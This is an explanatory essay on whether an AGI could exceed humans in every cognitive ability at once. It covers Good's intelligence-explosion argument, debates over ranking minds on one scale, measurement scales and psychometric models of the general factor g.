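# Could an AGI Exceed Humans in Every Cognitive Ability at Once? What "General" Capability Would Have to Mean

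## The claim and the argument it supports

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, roughly human-level cognitive ability. Authors differ on how broad it must be and which humans set the standard, but many arguments about the future of AI are based on the assumption that an AGI would match or exceed people in every kind of thinking, would know what humanity knows, and could therefore build better AI than people can.

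The reasoning goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 article by the British statistician I. J. Good (often cited as 1966). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

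The step to machine design is valid by definition, because the word "all" covers machine design along with contract law and poetry criticism. But the definition gives no reason to expect that anyone will build a machine that fits it.

Later definitions are a little looser. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, along with creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". If the definition requires only "virtually all" domains, Good's step no longer follows automatically, because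 a system could meet it and still be worse than people at AI design, if AI design were one of the exceptions. Anyone who thinks this is unlikely has to argue so from facts about AI design.

### Measuring an AI system against people

Good had no machine to measure. Researchers now measure AI systems all the time, and the vocabulary they use matters for what follows.

Most leading AI systems are built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Further training teaches the model to answer questions, write code and work through problems. On its own, the model only produces output, mostly text. The software around it, called a harness, gives it tools, memory and a way to act. For example, the harness might run code the model has written, feed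 the result back and repeat this until the task is done. The same model can do much better in one harness than in another, so a statement about what an AI system can do is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems, such as a few hundred exam questions with known answers. A system that scores well does not always perform as well on useful work outside the test. A system's capability profile is the set of its scores on many separate abilities.

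Profiles can be hard to compare. Suppose a person scores 60 on each of arithmetic, essay writing and making sense of a street scene, while an AI system scores 95, 80 and 35. The system has the higher average, 70 against 60, but it would be a poor choice to drive a car. One profile dominates another only if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one, so neither dominates here. The profile of Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to dominate every human's by a wide margin.

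### Four premises

To get from "someone has built an AGI" to "that AGI can build better AI", the usual argument relies on four premises:

- Scale: mental abilities lie on one scale, so that one can rank any two minds.
- Arrival: a system that reaches human level reaches it on all abilities together.
- Knowledge: such a system knows what humans know.
- Engineering: this knowledge includes how to build AI.

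The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, stated the scale premise openly. His first version of the argument assumes that there is such a thing as intelligence and that we can compare it between systems. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise finds it most natural to read Good as assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence. Good's definition does not require that reading, since dominance is a comparison made ability by ability and needs no overall score. The argument needs a scale when it treats "human level" as a point that a system passes on its way up, or when it describes intelligence as growing exponentially. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, a curve of rising intelligence needs a vertical axis on which to place the intelligences. Even calling a new machine "better" can be difficult, because general-purpose software that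 improves in one area may get worse in another, as Yampolskiy (2015) observes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

The arrival premise lets people infer one ability from another. If abilities rise together, a system that converses as well as an adult is probably close to adult level at planning, judging a group's mood and debugging software. Otherwise, its skill at conversation is weak evidence about its other abilities.

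Knowledge is separate from ability. A mind could be extremely quick and know nothing, like a gifted infant's. Arguments for self-improving AI often count knowledge among the machine's natural advantages. Yampolskiy, for example, lists "omniscience", meaning expert-level knowledge in all fields of science and absorption of all published works. The engineering premise concerns the part of that knowledge that covers AI research, and it includes the assumption, usually made without comment, that whoever has the knowledge can do the work.

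### Which conclusion needs which premise

The term "intelligence explosion" refers to several conclusions, which do not all need the same support. AI researchers remain divided on whether any such explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

| Conclusion | Scale | Arrival | Knowledge | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that does AI research speeds up AI progress | No | No | Only what AI research uses | Yes |
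| Machine intelligence, as a single quantity, grows far past the human level | Yes | No | Only what AI research uses | Yes |
| Any AGI, because it is general, can build its successor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People never need to invent anything again | No | All inventive abilities in the end, in any order | Whatever invention uses | Yes, or people do the building |

Recent work defends the conclusion in the top row. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research and development, and this workforce then produces still better systems. Skill at AI research is enough to start the loop. They expect AI companies to automate this work before most other kinds, because it is largely digital, has many clear measures of success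 and takes place in firms that hold unmatched data on their own workflows. They also allow that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow domains long before they become superhuman in general.

Good had reached a similar position before he wrote about ultraintelligence. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to set to work designing a better one. The requirement that it surpass everyone at everything came later, and this part of the argument does not need it.

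Chalmers showed how much can be argued without the scale premise. He replaced intelligence with any self-amplifying capacity, and offered programming ability as a candidate. Let G(x) be how much of the capacity a system x has, and G′(x) the most that x could give to a system it builds. The capacity is self-amplifying if humans can build something with more of it than they have, and if every later gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in G′. If the first machine has δ times as much of the capacity as its makers, the *n*th machine in the line has at least δⁿ times as much as they do. With δ = 1.1, a gain of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

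The proportionate gain is a strong assumption that none of the four premises supplies. If each gain were half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the line would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument and criticises the assumptions about growth.

An explosion in programming ability would also matter much less if other abilities didn't grow with it. Chalmers therefore adds the condition that the self-amplifying capacity correlates with other capacities that people care about, such as doing science or waging war. He says that whether it does is a substantive open question, and notes that correlations found among humans need not hold among machines. But a superb programmer with no gift for philosophy might still be able to write a program that is good at philosophy, so he suggests that programming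 ability need only correlate with the capacity to create systems with the other abilities. A machine could then begin with a very uneven profile, and its successors could fill the gaps. It could even begin below human level overall, although Chalmers thinks it unclear whether less intelligent systems would have the power to amplify themselves.

Another version of the argument compares the total cognitive labour of humans and AI systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human total, the combined total grows much faster, and technological progress speeds up. This argument doesn't require any single machine to excel at everything. But adding machine labour to human labour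 requires a common unit, and to that extent the argument still relies on the scale premise. If AI systems supply a vast amount of one kind of thinking and little of another that research also needs, the sum overstates how much research gets done.

The conclusion in the third row of the table is therefore harder to support than the others. Inferring competence at AI engineering from generality alone requires the arrival, knowledge and engineering premises together.

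### Two meanings of "at once"

The claim that an AGI would exceed humans in every ability at once could mean that a single system would have all these superhuman abilities at the same time, or that all its abilities would pass the human level at the same moment. The evidence for the two readings is quite different.

Machines as a class can no longer pass humans in every cognitive ability at the same moment, because they have already passed them in some abilities before others. Calculators outdid people at arithmetic decades before chess programs outdid them at chess. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is sympathetic to Good's argument, describes computers surpassing human abilities in new ways every year, starting with a 1956 program that proved mathematical theorems. A new model may still pass people in several abilities where the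 previous version had not, but it would then tend to be well above the human level in the abilities where its predecessors already had.

If one system does come to exceed humans in every cognitive ability, it will probably have surpassed them in most abilities long before the last. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept this in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models already are. There may never be a period in which AI is merely at human level in every ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel repeat the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who wait for a humanlike AI as the sign that superintelligence is near may miss its approach. For self-improvement, the date that matters is when AI surpasses humans at AI engineering, which could come early or late in the sequence.

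The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 against the reading in which one system has every ability. Machines as a class can beat any individual at running, lifting or precise cutting, he wrote, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. He expected the same of artificial minds. The strength of this objection depends on what counts as one machine. A harness can let a language model use a chess engine, a calculator and a thousand copies of itself, and Genewein and colleagues are willing to count a collective of millions of instances as a single superintelligence.

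### Which humans?

A definition of "human level" must also specify which humans are the comparison. The literature often uses a typical adult, the best expert in each field, or all of humanity combined.

Genewein and colleagues measure AGI against the typical adult, defining it as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Good, with "any man however clever", and Bostrom, in his 1998 definition, compare the machine with the best expert in each field. This expert is a composite, since nobody is at once the leading surgeon, topologist and negotiator, and a machine could beat every living person overall and still lose to the composite in some field. Bostrom's 2014 book describes a later stage, at which a system matches the combined intellectual capability of humanity. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for superintelligence nearly as high, requiring a system to reliably outperform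 tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. They fix the year because people with better tools can do more, and people who were free to build a superintelligence first could use it to match the system at anything.

A larger group does not always set a higher standard. Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community are superintelligences, partly because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the best individual answer for the collective wherever an individual does better than a group.

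Theorem proving shows how much it matters which humans a program is compared with. Good (1962) described early programs that proved elementary theorems, including that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. The proof compares the triangle with its mirror image. The two match in two sides and the angle between them, so they are congruent and the base angles must be equal. Good thought some of the programs' proofs were better than those the programmers would have found. Many adults could not produce this proof unaided, so the program does well compared with a typical adult, but it was far behind the best geometer of its day.

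By 2026 the same ability looks different. Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which means that a solution of the equations for fluid flow, with an outside force acting on the fluid, can break down after a finite time. On that problem AI went beyond the best expert, though an expert may still be able to prove other theorems that the same system cannot. Whether AI also went beyond humanity combined depends on what "combined" means. The proof goes beyond what mathematicians had achieved, but nobody knows whether ten thousand of them, well coordinated and working on this one question for ten years, would have found it too.

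## Whether minds can be ranked on a single scale

The best-known attack on the scale premise is Kelly's 2017 essay, which argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. Kelly wrote that people who expect superhuman AI tend to picture intelligence as a single quantity like loudness, with small animals at the low end, geniuses near the top and machines about to go higher. If that were right, it should be possible to rank a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla by intelligence, but he knew of no scientific evidence for any such order. Each animal is good at different things. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do, but it is unintelligent in most other respects.

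Kelly saw the human mind as another such bundle, made up of deduction, spatial reasoning, emotional intelligence, several kinds of memory and more. He also argued from engineering that designers always have to trade one quality against another, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialised one.

Kelly has kept to this view. *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, a later post on his blog, The Technium, compares intelligence to water, which people took for an element until they learned to split it. In *three modes of cognition*, from February 2026, he proposed three broad components: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of how the physical world behaves, and continuous learning. He wrote that language models already greatly exceed people in the first and lack the last. So he objects to adding the dimensions up, but not to comparing machines with people within one dimension.

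### Orders, weights and dominance

A total order is a ranking in which, for any two items, either one ranks above the other or they tie. People's heights form a total order. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. Dominance gives only a partial order, because two profiles can each be ahead of the other on some ability.

A weighted average turns profiles into a total order. One gives each ability a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, multiplies each score by its weight and sums the results. Take two AI systems and a person, with scores on three abilities:

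| | Mathematics | Planning | Conversation | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 70 | 66.7 | 56 | 40 |
| System B | 60 | 70 | 60 | 63.3 | 66 | 60 |
| Person | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With equal weights, A leads B by 66.7 to 63.3. If planning gets a weight of 0.6 and the other two abilities get 0.2 each, B leads by 66 to 56. B overtakes A once planning's weight exceeds 0.4, if the other two abilities share the rest equally. The scores don't determine whether planning's weight should be above or below 0.4.

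B beats the person under every weighting, because B's average can never fall below its lowest score, 60, and the person's average is always 50. A also beats the person on both averages in the table, but it is behind on planning, and a weight above 0.75 on planning (again with the rest shared equally) puts the person ahead. In general, a profile that dominates another can't fall behind it under any weighting, but a profile that trails on even one ability will fall behind if that ability is given enough weight.

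Having many dimensions rules out a universal ranking, in which every pair of minds has a definite order, but it does not rule out a system that is better than people on every dimension. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for such a system. The phrase is unclear when a system is better than people on some dimensions and worse on others.

The choice of weights is also less arbitrary for a particular job. One can find out how much planning and conversation contribute to running a warehouse well. The weights may be quite different for a tutor, so a ranking of systems for one job doesn't carry over to intelligence in general.

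### What counts as human level

Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize "human-level intelligence" as a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people tend to stop counting an ability as a mark of intelligence once a machine has it. For example, people considered mastery of chess a pinnacle of human intellect until programs achieved it.

To show that the standard is vague, they imagine someone who sorts all cognitive work into types of task, weights each type, measures a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a formula that penalises gross incompetence at anything important. One such scheme, Model X, might put the system's general intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. The last column of the table applies a crude version of such a penalty by scoring each mind on its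 weakest ability. It ranks the person above system A, while both averages ranked system A higher.

Philosophers disagree about whether AI has already reached human-level intelligence. In February 2026, the same month as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper, Eddy Chen, David Danks and two colleagues argued that large language models have. Readers of the philosophy blog Leiter Reports could debate the claim under its post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). More test results would not necessarily settle the disagreement, because two people can agree on every score in a profile and still disagree about whether the profile as a whole amounts to human level.

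The charge that the standard is unprincipled is an objection to using humans as the benchmark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that apes presumably have general intelligence too, although they are bad at spelling. A human standard gives a lot of weight to things people find easy, such as acquiring a language, and little to things they find hard, such as abstract logic or keeping many items in mind. A list of abilities based on bats would presumably include sonar.

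Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose describing AI as "strange intelligence". Unlike a familiar intelligence, which thinks like us, a strange one combines superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns that people rarely show, sometimes within a single domain. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels what is in a picture. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives it an absurd label. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that classifiers respond consistently to features that are present in the data but that people cannot see, which counts against some critics' conclusion that classifiers have no real grasp of what they label. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes those as proof that humans lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that one bizarre mistake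 does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that a high IQ test score does not show that it has broad abilities.

They also expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ, but this forecast doesn't follow from the rest of their case. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different profile of abilities. But a machine's profile could be very different and still be higher on every ability, as with scores of 95, 55 and 300 against a person's 50, 50 and 50.

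### Replies to Kelly

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) parodied this kind of argument a few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared. The paper, dated 1 April, purports to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human, though it concedes in a footnote that lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". One of its seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it could refer to height, weight, volume or the logarithm of girth times height squared, and any machine will surely be larger than people on some of these measures and smaller on others.

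The joke works because everyone knows of things, such as cargo ships, that are larger than a person on every measure anyone would think to use. It shows that a comparison can be meaningful even when it involves many measures, but not that intelligence is like size. Height, weight and volume are few, easy to measure and related by geometry. Doubling an object's height while keeping its shape and material the same multiplies its volume and weight by eight. Skill at algebra and skill at calming an angry customer have no such simple relationship.

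*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, replies directly to Kelly. It accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Its example is playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, judging pitches, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is far better than the post's author at each of these skills, and therefore vastly better at playing center field.

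A reader commenting on the post objected that baseball coaches know the component skills of a center fielder and can measure them objectively, but it is not obvious that anyone can do the same for intelligence. The objection is fair because, although dominance removes the need to weight abilities, somebody still has to choose which ones to list. Each addition gives people another chance to outperform AI. If the list includes finding buried acorns, no human dominates a squirrel. A claim that AI exceeds humans in "every" ability is therefore only as definite as the list, and The Technium holds that nobody yet knows what the elements of cognition are.

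Even if Kelly is right about trade-offs, a generalist machine that loses to specialised ones can still beat people. System B is worse than A at both mathematics and conversation, but it still dominates the person. Trade-offs would guarantee that people stay better at something only if machines had to work within the same limits as people, and machines can use far more energy, memory and hardware than a brain.

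He also argued that every dimension of intelligence must have a limit, and asked what evidence shows that humans are not already at it. Where humans are at the limit, a machine can only match them. A careful adult plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better, though it can play faster. So nothing could exceed people in every ability if the list includes such games. Dominance is the more sensible test because it allows for ties.

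In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell also said that a machine could exceed people on all relevant dimensions, but he did not think the reply to Kelly depended on this. He noted that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees survive because people allow it. The example shows that one species can have power over another without exceeding it in every ability, provided it is ahead on the abilities that decide who controls what, though it doesn't establish a universal ranking. Someone worried about what AI might do needs to know which abilities those are, and there may well be only a few.

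### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Some sceptics go further than Kelly and doubt that the idea of a generally superior mind is coherent. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued this in an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published as Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so a basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team that wants to win would be stupid for one that wants to lose. He inferred that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that progress in AI will produce better and better gadgets but no omnipotent superintelligence.

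Aaronson said he had no definition of superintelligence and instead gave the example of an AI that would respond to everything as Albert Einstein would have, but think a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would arrive at special relativity within hours. Such a mind is possible in principle if the brain is a kind of computer, because a detailed enough simulation of Einstein's brain would behave this way.

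Pinker answered that Einstein's genius did not extend to many other areas. In the early 1950s, for example, Einstein thought that only a world government could prevent humanity's destruction, and a machine that produced such opinions in seconds would not strike everyone as superintelligent. Pinker added that a thousandfold gain in speed hardly matters in a search through possible theories, because the number of theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts in that search as well as the extra speed.

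Both of them have a point if we compare profiles. The fast Einstein dominates the original because it can do everything he could do, sooner, so it is the better mind however we weight the abilities. But it doesn't dominate humanity, because speed cannot turn a mediocre political thinker into a good one. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all working together in thousands of copies. That group comes much closer to dominating the best human in each field, because it combines many uneven profiles.

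When Pinker and Aaronson resumed their debate, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anyone can imagine but nobody will ever encounter. In Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* this comes across as a retreat from calling the idea incoherent to calling it unachievable. Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why anyone would want a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult sums. Each task was hard, as the sceptic would have said, but he would have been wrong to conclude that no single machine could ever do them all. Pinker's own example of a hard task was driving, and he thought AI was years if not decades from surpassing people at it. Less than four years later, Kelly wrote that AI drives Waymo's cars better than humans do.

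### How much correlation matters

Physical fitness has many dimensions too. One person sprints faster and another jumps higher, and no formula settles which of them is fitter. People still talk sensibly about fitness, because those who are good at one kind of exertion tend to be good at others. A regular runner will probably beat an office worker who never exercises at most events, whatever weights the judges choose. Pinker thinks of general intelligence in humans this way, as something like a total score in the pentathlon: a useful summary of how people differ that says nothing about how bodies work. (Scores on different mental tests do rise together across people.)

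Positive correlation between abilities brings a partial order of minds closer to a total one. Suppose two minds score randomly and independently on each ability, with no ties. With three abilities, the chance that one mind dominates the other is one in four. With ten, it is one in 512, so almost every pair is incomparable. If the abilities always rise and fall together, one mind always dominates the other, and a single number is enough to rank them.

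The same arithmetic applies to forecasts about a future AI system. Suppose a forecaster gives the system a 90 per cent chance of exceeding people on each of ten abilities. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that it exceeds them on all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that the system exceeds people on either all ten or none, the chance is 90 per cent. If the abilities form two independent blocks of five, with perfect correlation within each block, the chance is 81 per cent. The chance can fall below 35 per cent if doing well on one ability tends to come at the expense of another, as in Kelly's trade-offs, because the failures are then spread over more scenarios. In the extreme case, every scenario contains exactly one failure, and the chance of exceeding people on all ten is zero.

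A forecaster can be confident that an AGI would exceed humans in each ability and still have little reason to expect it to exceed them in all abilities at once. If there are ten abilities and the outcomes are independent, for example, the forecaster would need to be about 99 per cent sure of each to be 90 per cent sure of all ten.

A longer list of abilities makes it harder to exceed humans in all of them. The Technium reports that when Kelly asked a chatbot to draw up a periodic table of cognition, it suggested 49 elements. If an AGI had an independent 90 per cent chance of exceeding humans in each, its chance of exceeding them in all 49 would be about 0.6 per cent. But someone who splits "memory" into five kinds has probably produced five abilities that largely vary together, and treating them as independent counts the same risk several times, which makes the result too low.

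Whether AI systems can be ranked on a single scale depends on how abilities correlate across the systems that developers might build. Correlations across people may not carry over to those systems. For example, fit people tend to be good at both running and swimming, but a car's speed is no evidence that it can float.

### Why equal steps need not be equal amounts

Even for a single ability, a score may contain less information than it appears to. An ordinal scale gives only the order. On an interval scale, equal steps also represent equal amounts, and a ratio scale adds a true zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Celsius is an interval scale. Going from 1 to 2 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 2 to 3, but 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1. Kelvin, which starts at absolute zero, is a ratio scale. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness is only ordinal. It ranks minerals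 by which scratches which, so its steps can represent very different amounts of hardness. Notes from the Circus, an online newsletter, gives the example that corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard.

An IQ score shows how far a person is from the average of a reference group, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70. The psychologist Joel Michell argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if its amounts add up, as lengths do. He said researchers have to establish this separately from building a test, and he accused psychologists of skipping that step.

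The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same complaint about measures of AI. A pupil who gets six questions out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50 per cent better. The value of a further gain on a benchmark depends on the job. An autopilot that is right 99 per cent of the time is useless, because the last fraction of a per cent matters most, whereas a system that makes scientific breakthroughs in 1 per cent of its attempts would be transformative. On composite measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the size of a gain depends partly on the statistical model used to calculate the scores.

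Ratings based on contests, such as Elo ratings in chess, have a meaningful unit, the odds of winning. But the best chess programs now never lose to a human, so by that measure they would be infinitely better at chess, and few people would call them that.

The essay gives the example of the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes were units of ability, this 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which came to 293 minutes. Counted in doublings, the update added about 1.3, while going from one minute to 293 took about 8. Both ways of counting rank the two models in the same order, but they give opposite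 impressions of how fast AI is moving.

Any claim that intelligence will grow exponentially has this problem. A quantity that goes 1, 2, 4, 8 on one scale goes 0, 1, 2, 3 on a logarithmic one, so whether its growth is exponential depends on the scale, unless something fixes the unit. Weighted averages have the same problem. Suppose a new mathematics test keeps everyone in the same order but gives system A a score of 75 instead of 90. A's equally weighted average drops from 66.7 to 61.7, and B takes the lead with 63.3, although nobody's ability has changed.

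Dominance is unaffected because it depends only on the order on each ability, and B still beats the person on the new test. To say that a machine exceeds people at everything, one needs a list of abilities and tests that rank minds correctly on each. To say by how much, or how quickly the gap is growing, one also needs units, which most mental abilities don't yet have. Such units may still be developed. Early thermometers also gave conflicting readings, because neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, and scientists had to refine instruments and theory together for a long time before a degree meant the same amount of warming everywhere on the scale.

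## Why human abilities correlate

The best support for the arrival premise comes from people. Someone who is better than most at defining words will probably also be better than most at mental arithmetic and at picturing a shape turned on its side, although these tasks seem to have little in common. Whether we should expect the same pattern in machines depends on why human abilities correlate, which psychologists have argued about for more than a century.

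### Correlations, components and factors

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. At 1, any increase in one score comes with a proportional increase in the other. At 0, high scores on one test don't tend to go with high scores on the other. If two tests have the same spread of scores and correlate at 0.5, people who score 10 points above average on one typically score about 5 points above average on the other.

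Researchers use two main methods to condense the correlations among many tests. Principal component analysis finds the weighted total of the scores that spreads people out the most, called the first component. Its share of the variance, a measure of spread, shows how much of the difference between people a single number can capture. With ten tests, the share is 10 per cent if none of them correlate and 100 per cent if they all correlate perfectly.

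Factor analysis models each test score as a contribution from one or more unobserved factors plus a part specific to that test. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with the factor. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should therefore correlate at 0.4. *Factor Analysis*, a chapter of statistics lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes factor analysis, which is meant to preserve correlations, from principal components, which are meant to preserve variance.

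### Spearman's schoolboys

The English psychologist Charles Spearman pioneered factor analysis. The most striking data in his 1904 paper came from 22 boys at a preparatory school, all of whom took music lessons. He had their examination results in four subjects and a ranking of their musical talent. He also measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. All 15 correlations were positive:

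| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Spearman found that musical talent correlated more strongly with performance in Classics than with the ability to tell pitches apart. He concluded that dissimilar kinds of mental work correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

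Twenty-two boys are a very small sample, but hundreds of later studies have found the same pattern, known as the positive manifold. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the first component, which psychologists call the general factor, or g, typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance.

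Correlations of this size still leave people with uneven profiles. If ten tests all correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people outscores the other on all ten is 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent. In the other 82 per cent of cases, each person beats the other on at least one test. If the abilities were independent, the chance of one person winning on all ten would be only 1 in 512.

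### The three levels of the CHC model

Some tests correlate more strongly than others. Vocabulary goes more closely with reading comprehension than with mental rotation, for example. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after three psychologists, accounts for these clusters by arranging abilities in three levels. At the top is g. Below it are about 16 broad abilities, including:

- fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems
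- comprehension-knowledge, which vocabulary tests measure
- short-term memory, as in repeating a string of digits
- visual processing, which includes mental rotation
- processing speed on simple tasks.

The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025). Some researchers have also used the scheme to score AI systems.

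Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) argue in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that CHC, though often called a theory of intelligence, is only a model of how abilities vary together. It organises the differences between people but doesn't explain the mental processes people use to solve problems.

### A summary or a cause

Psychologists generally agree that g is a good statistical summary of test scores, but they disagree about whether a single capacity in the brain causes the correlations among them.

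Finding a general factor doesn't settle this. Kovacs and Conway point out that whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, it is mathematically certain that factor analysis can extract a factor that correlates positively with every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the two possibilities with thermometers and economic indexes. If someone reads a set of mediocre thermometers in many places, factor analysis of the readings will yield one factor, temperature, which causes them. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it doesn't cause any of them.

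The g factor describes differences between people. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think and would still have mental limitations, but would have no g because there would be nobody left to differ from. They also argue that people don't use one general ability for every task. Damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, while damage elsewhere can do the reverse.

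Some people who believe in a single cause think it could be a property that affects every part of the brain, rather than an ability. Spearman suggested mental energy, and the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested the speed of mental operations. Others have proposed brain size or working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. These properties do seem to matter, but none is generally accepted as the cause of g. The condition of the brain's white matter, its long-distance wiring, is a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g.

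### Thomson's sampling model

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if there is no general capacity. He suggested that each test draws on many small mental processes and that tests correlate because they share some of them.

Suppose there are 100 such processes, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in any other. Each test uses a random 50, and the score is the sum of the person's strengths in those 50. Any two tests will have 25 processes in common on average, because each test uses half of the 100.

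If each process has a variance of 1, each test score has a variance of 50, because the variances of independent processes add. The two scores vary together only through the 25 shared processes, so their covariance is 25. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √50 × √50, which gives 25/50, or 0.5.

If *n* tests all correlate at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, the share is 5.5/10, or 55 per cent, and the other nine components account for 5 per cent each. The number of processes that two tests share would vary by chance, mostly between 20 and 30, so most correlations would fall between 0.4 and 0.6. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a general factor about as strong as the human one, although the mind that produced them has 100 unrelated parts.

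Thomson simulated his model with a deck of cards and 5,220 rolls of dice. *Factor Analysis* repeats the simulation by computer with 50 people, 11 tests and 500 processes. In the first run, a single factor accounted for 39 per cent of the variance. Over 200 runs, the standard statistical test for whether one factor is enough gave almost exactly the results expected if there really were only one.

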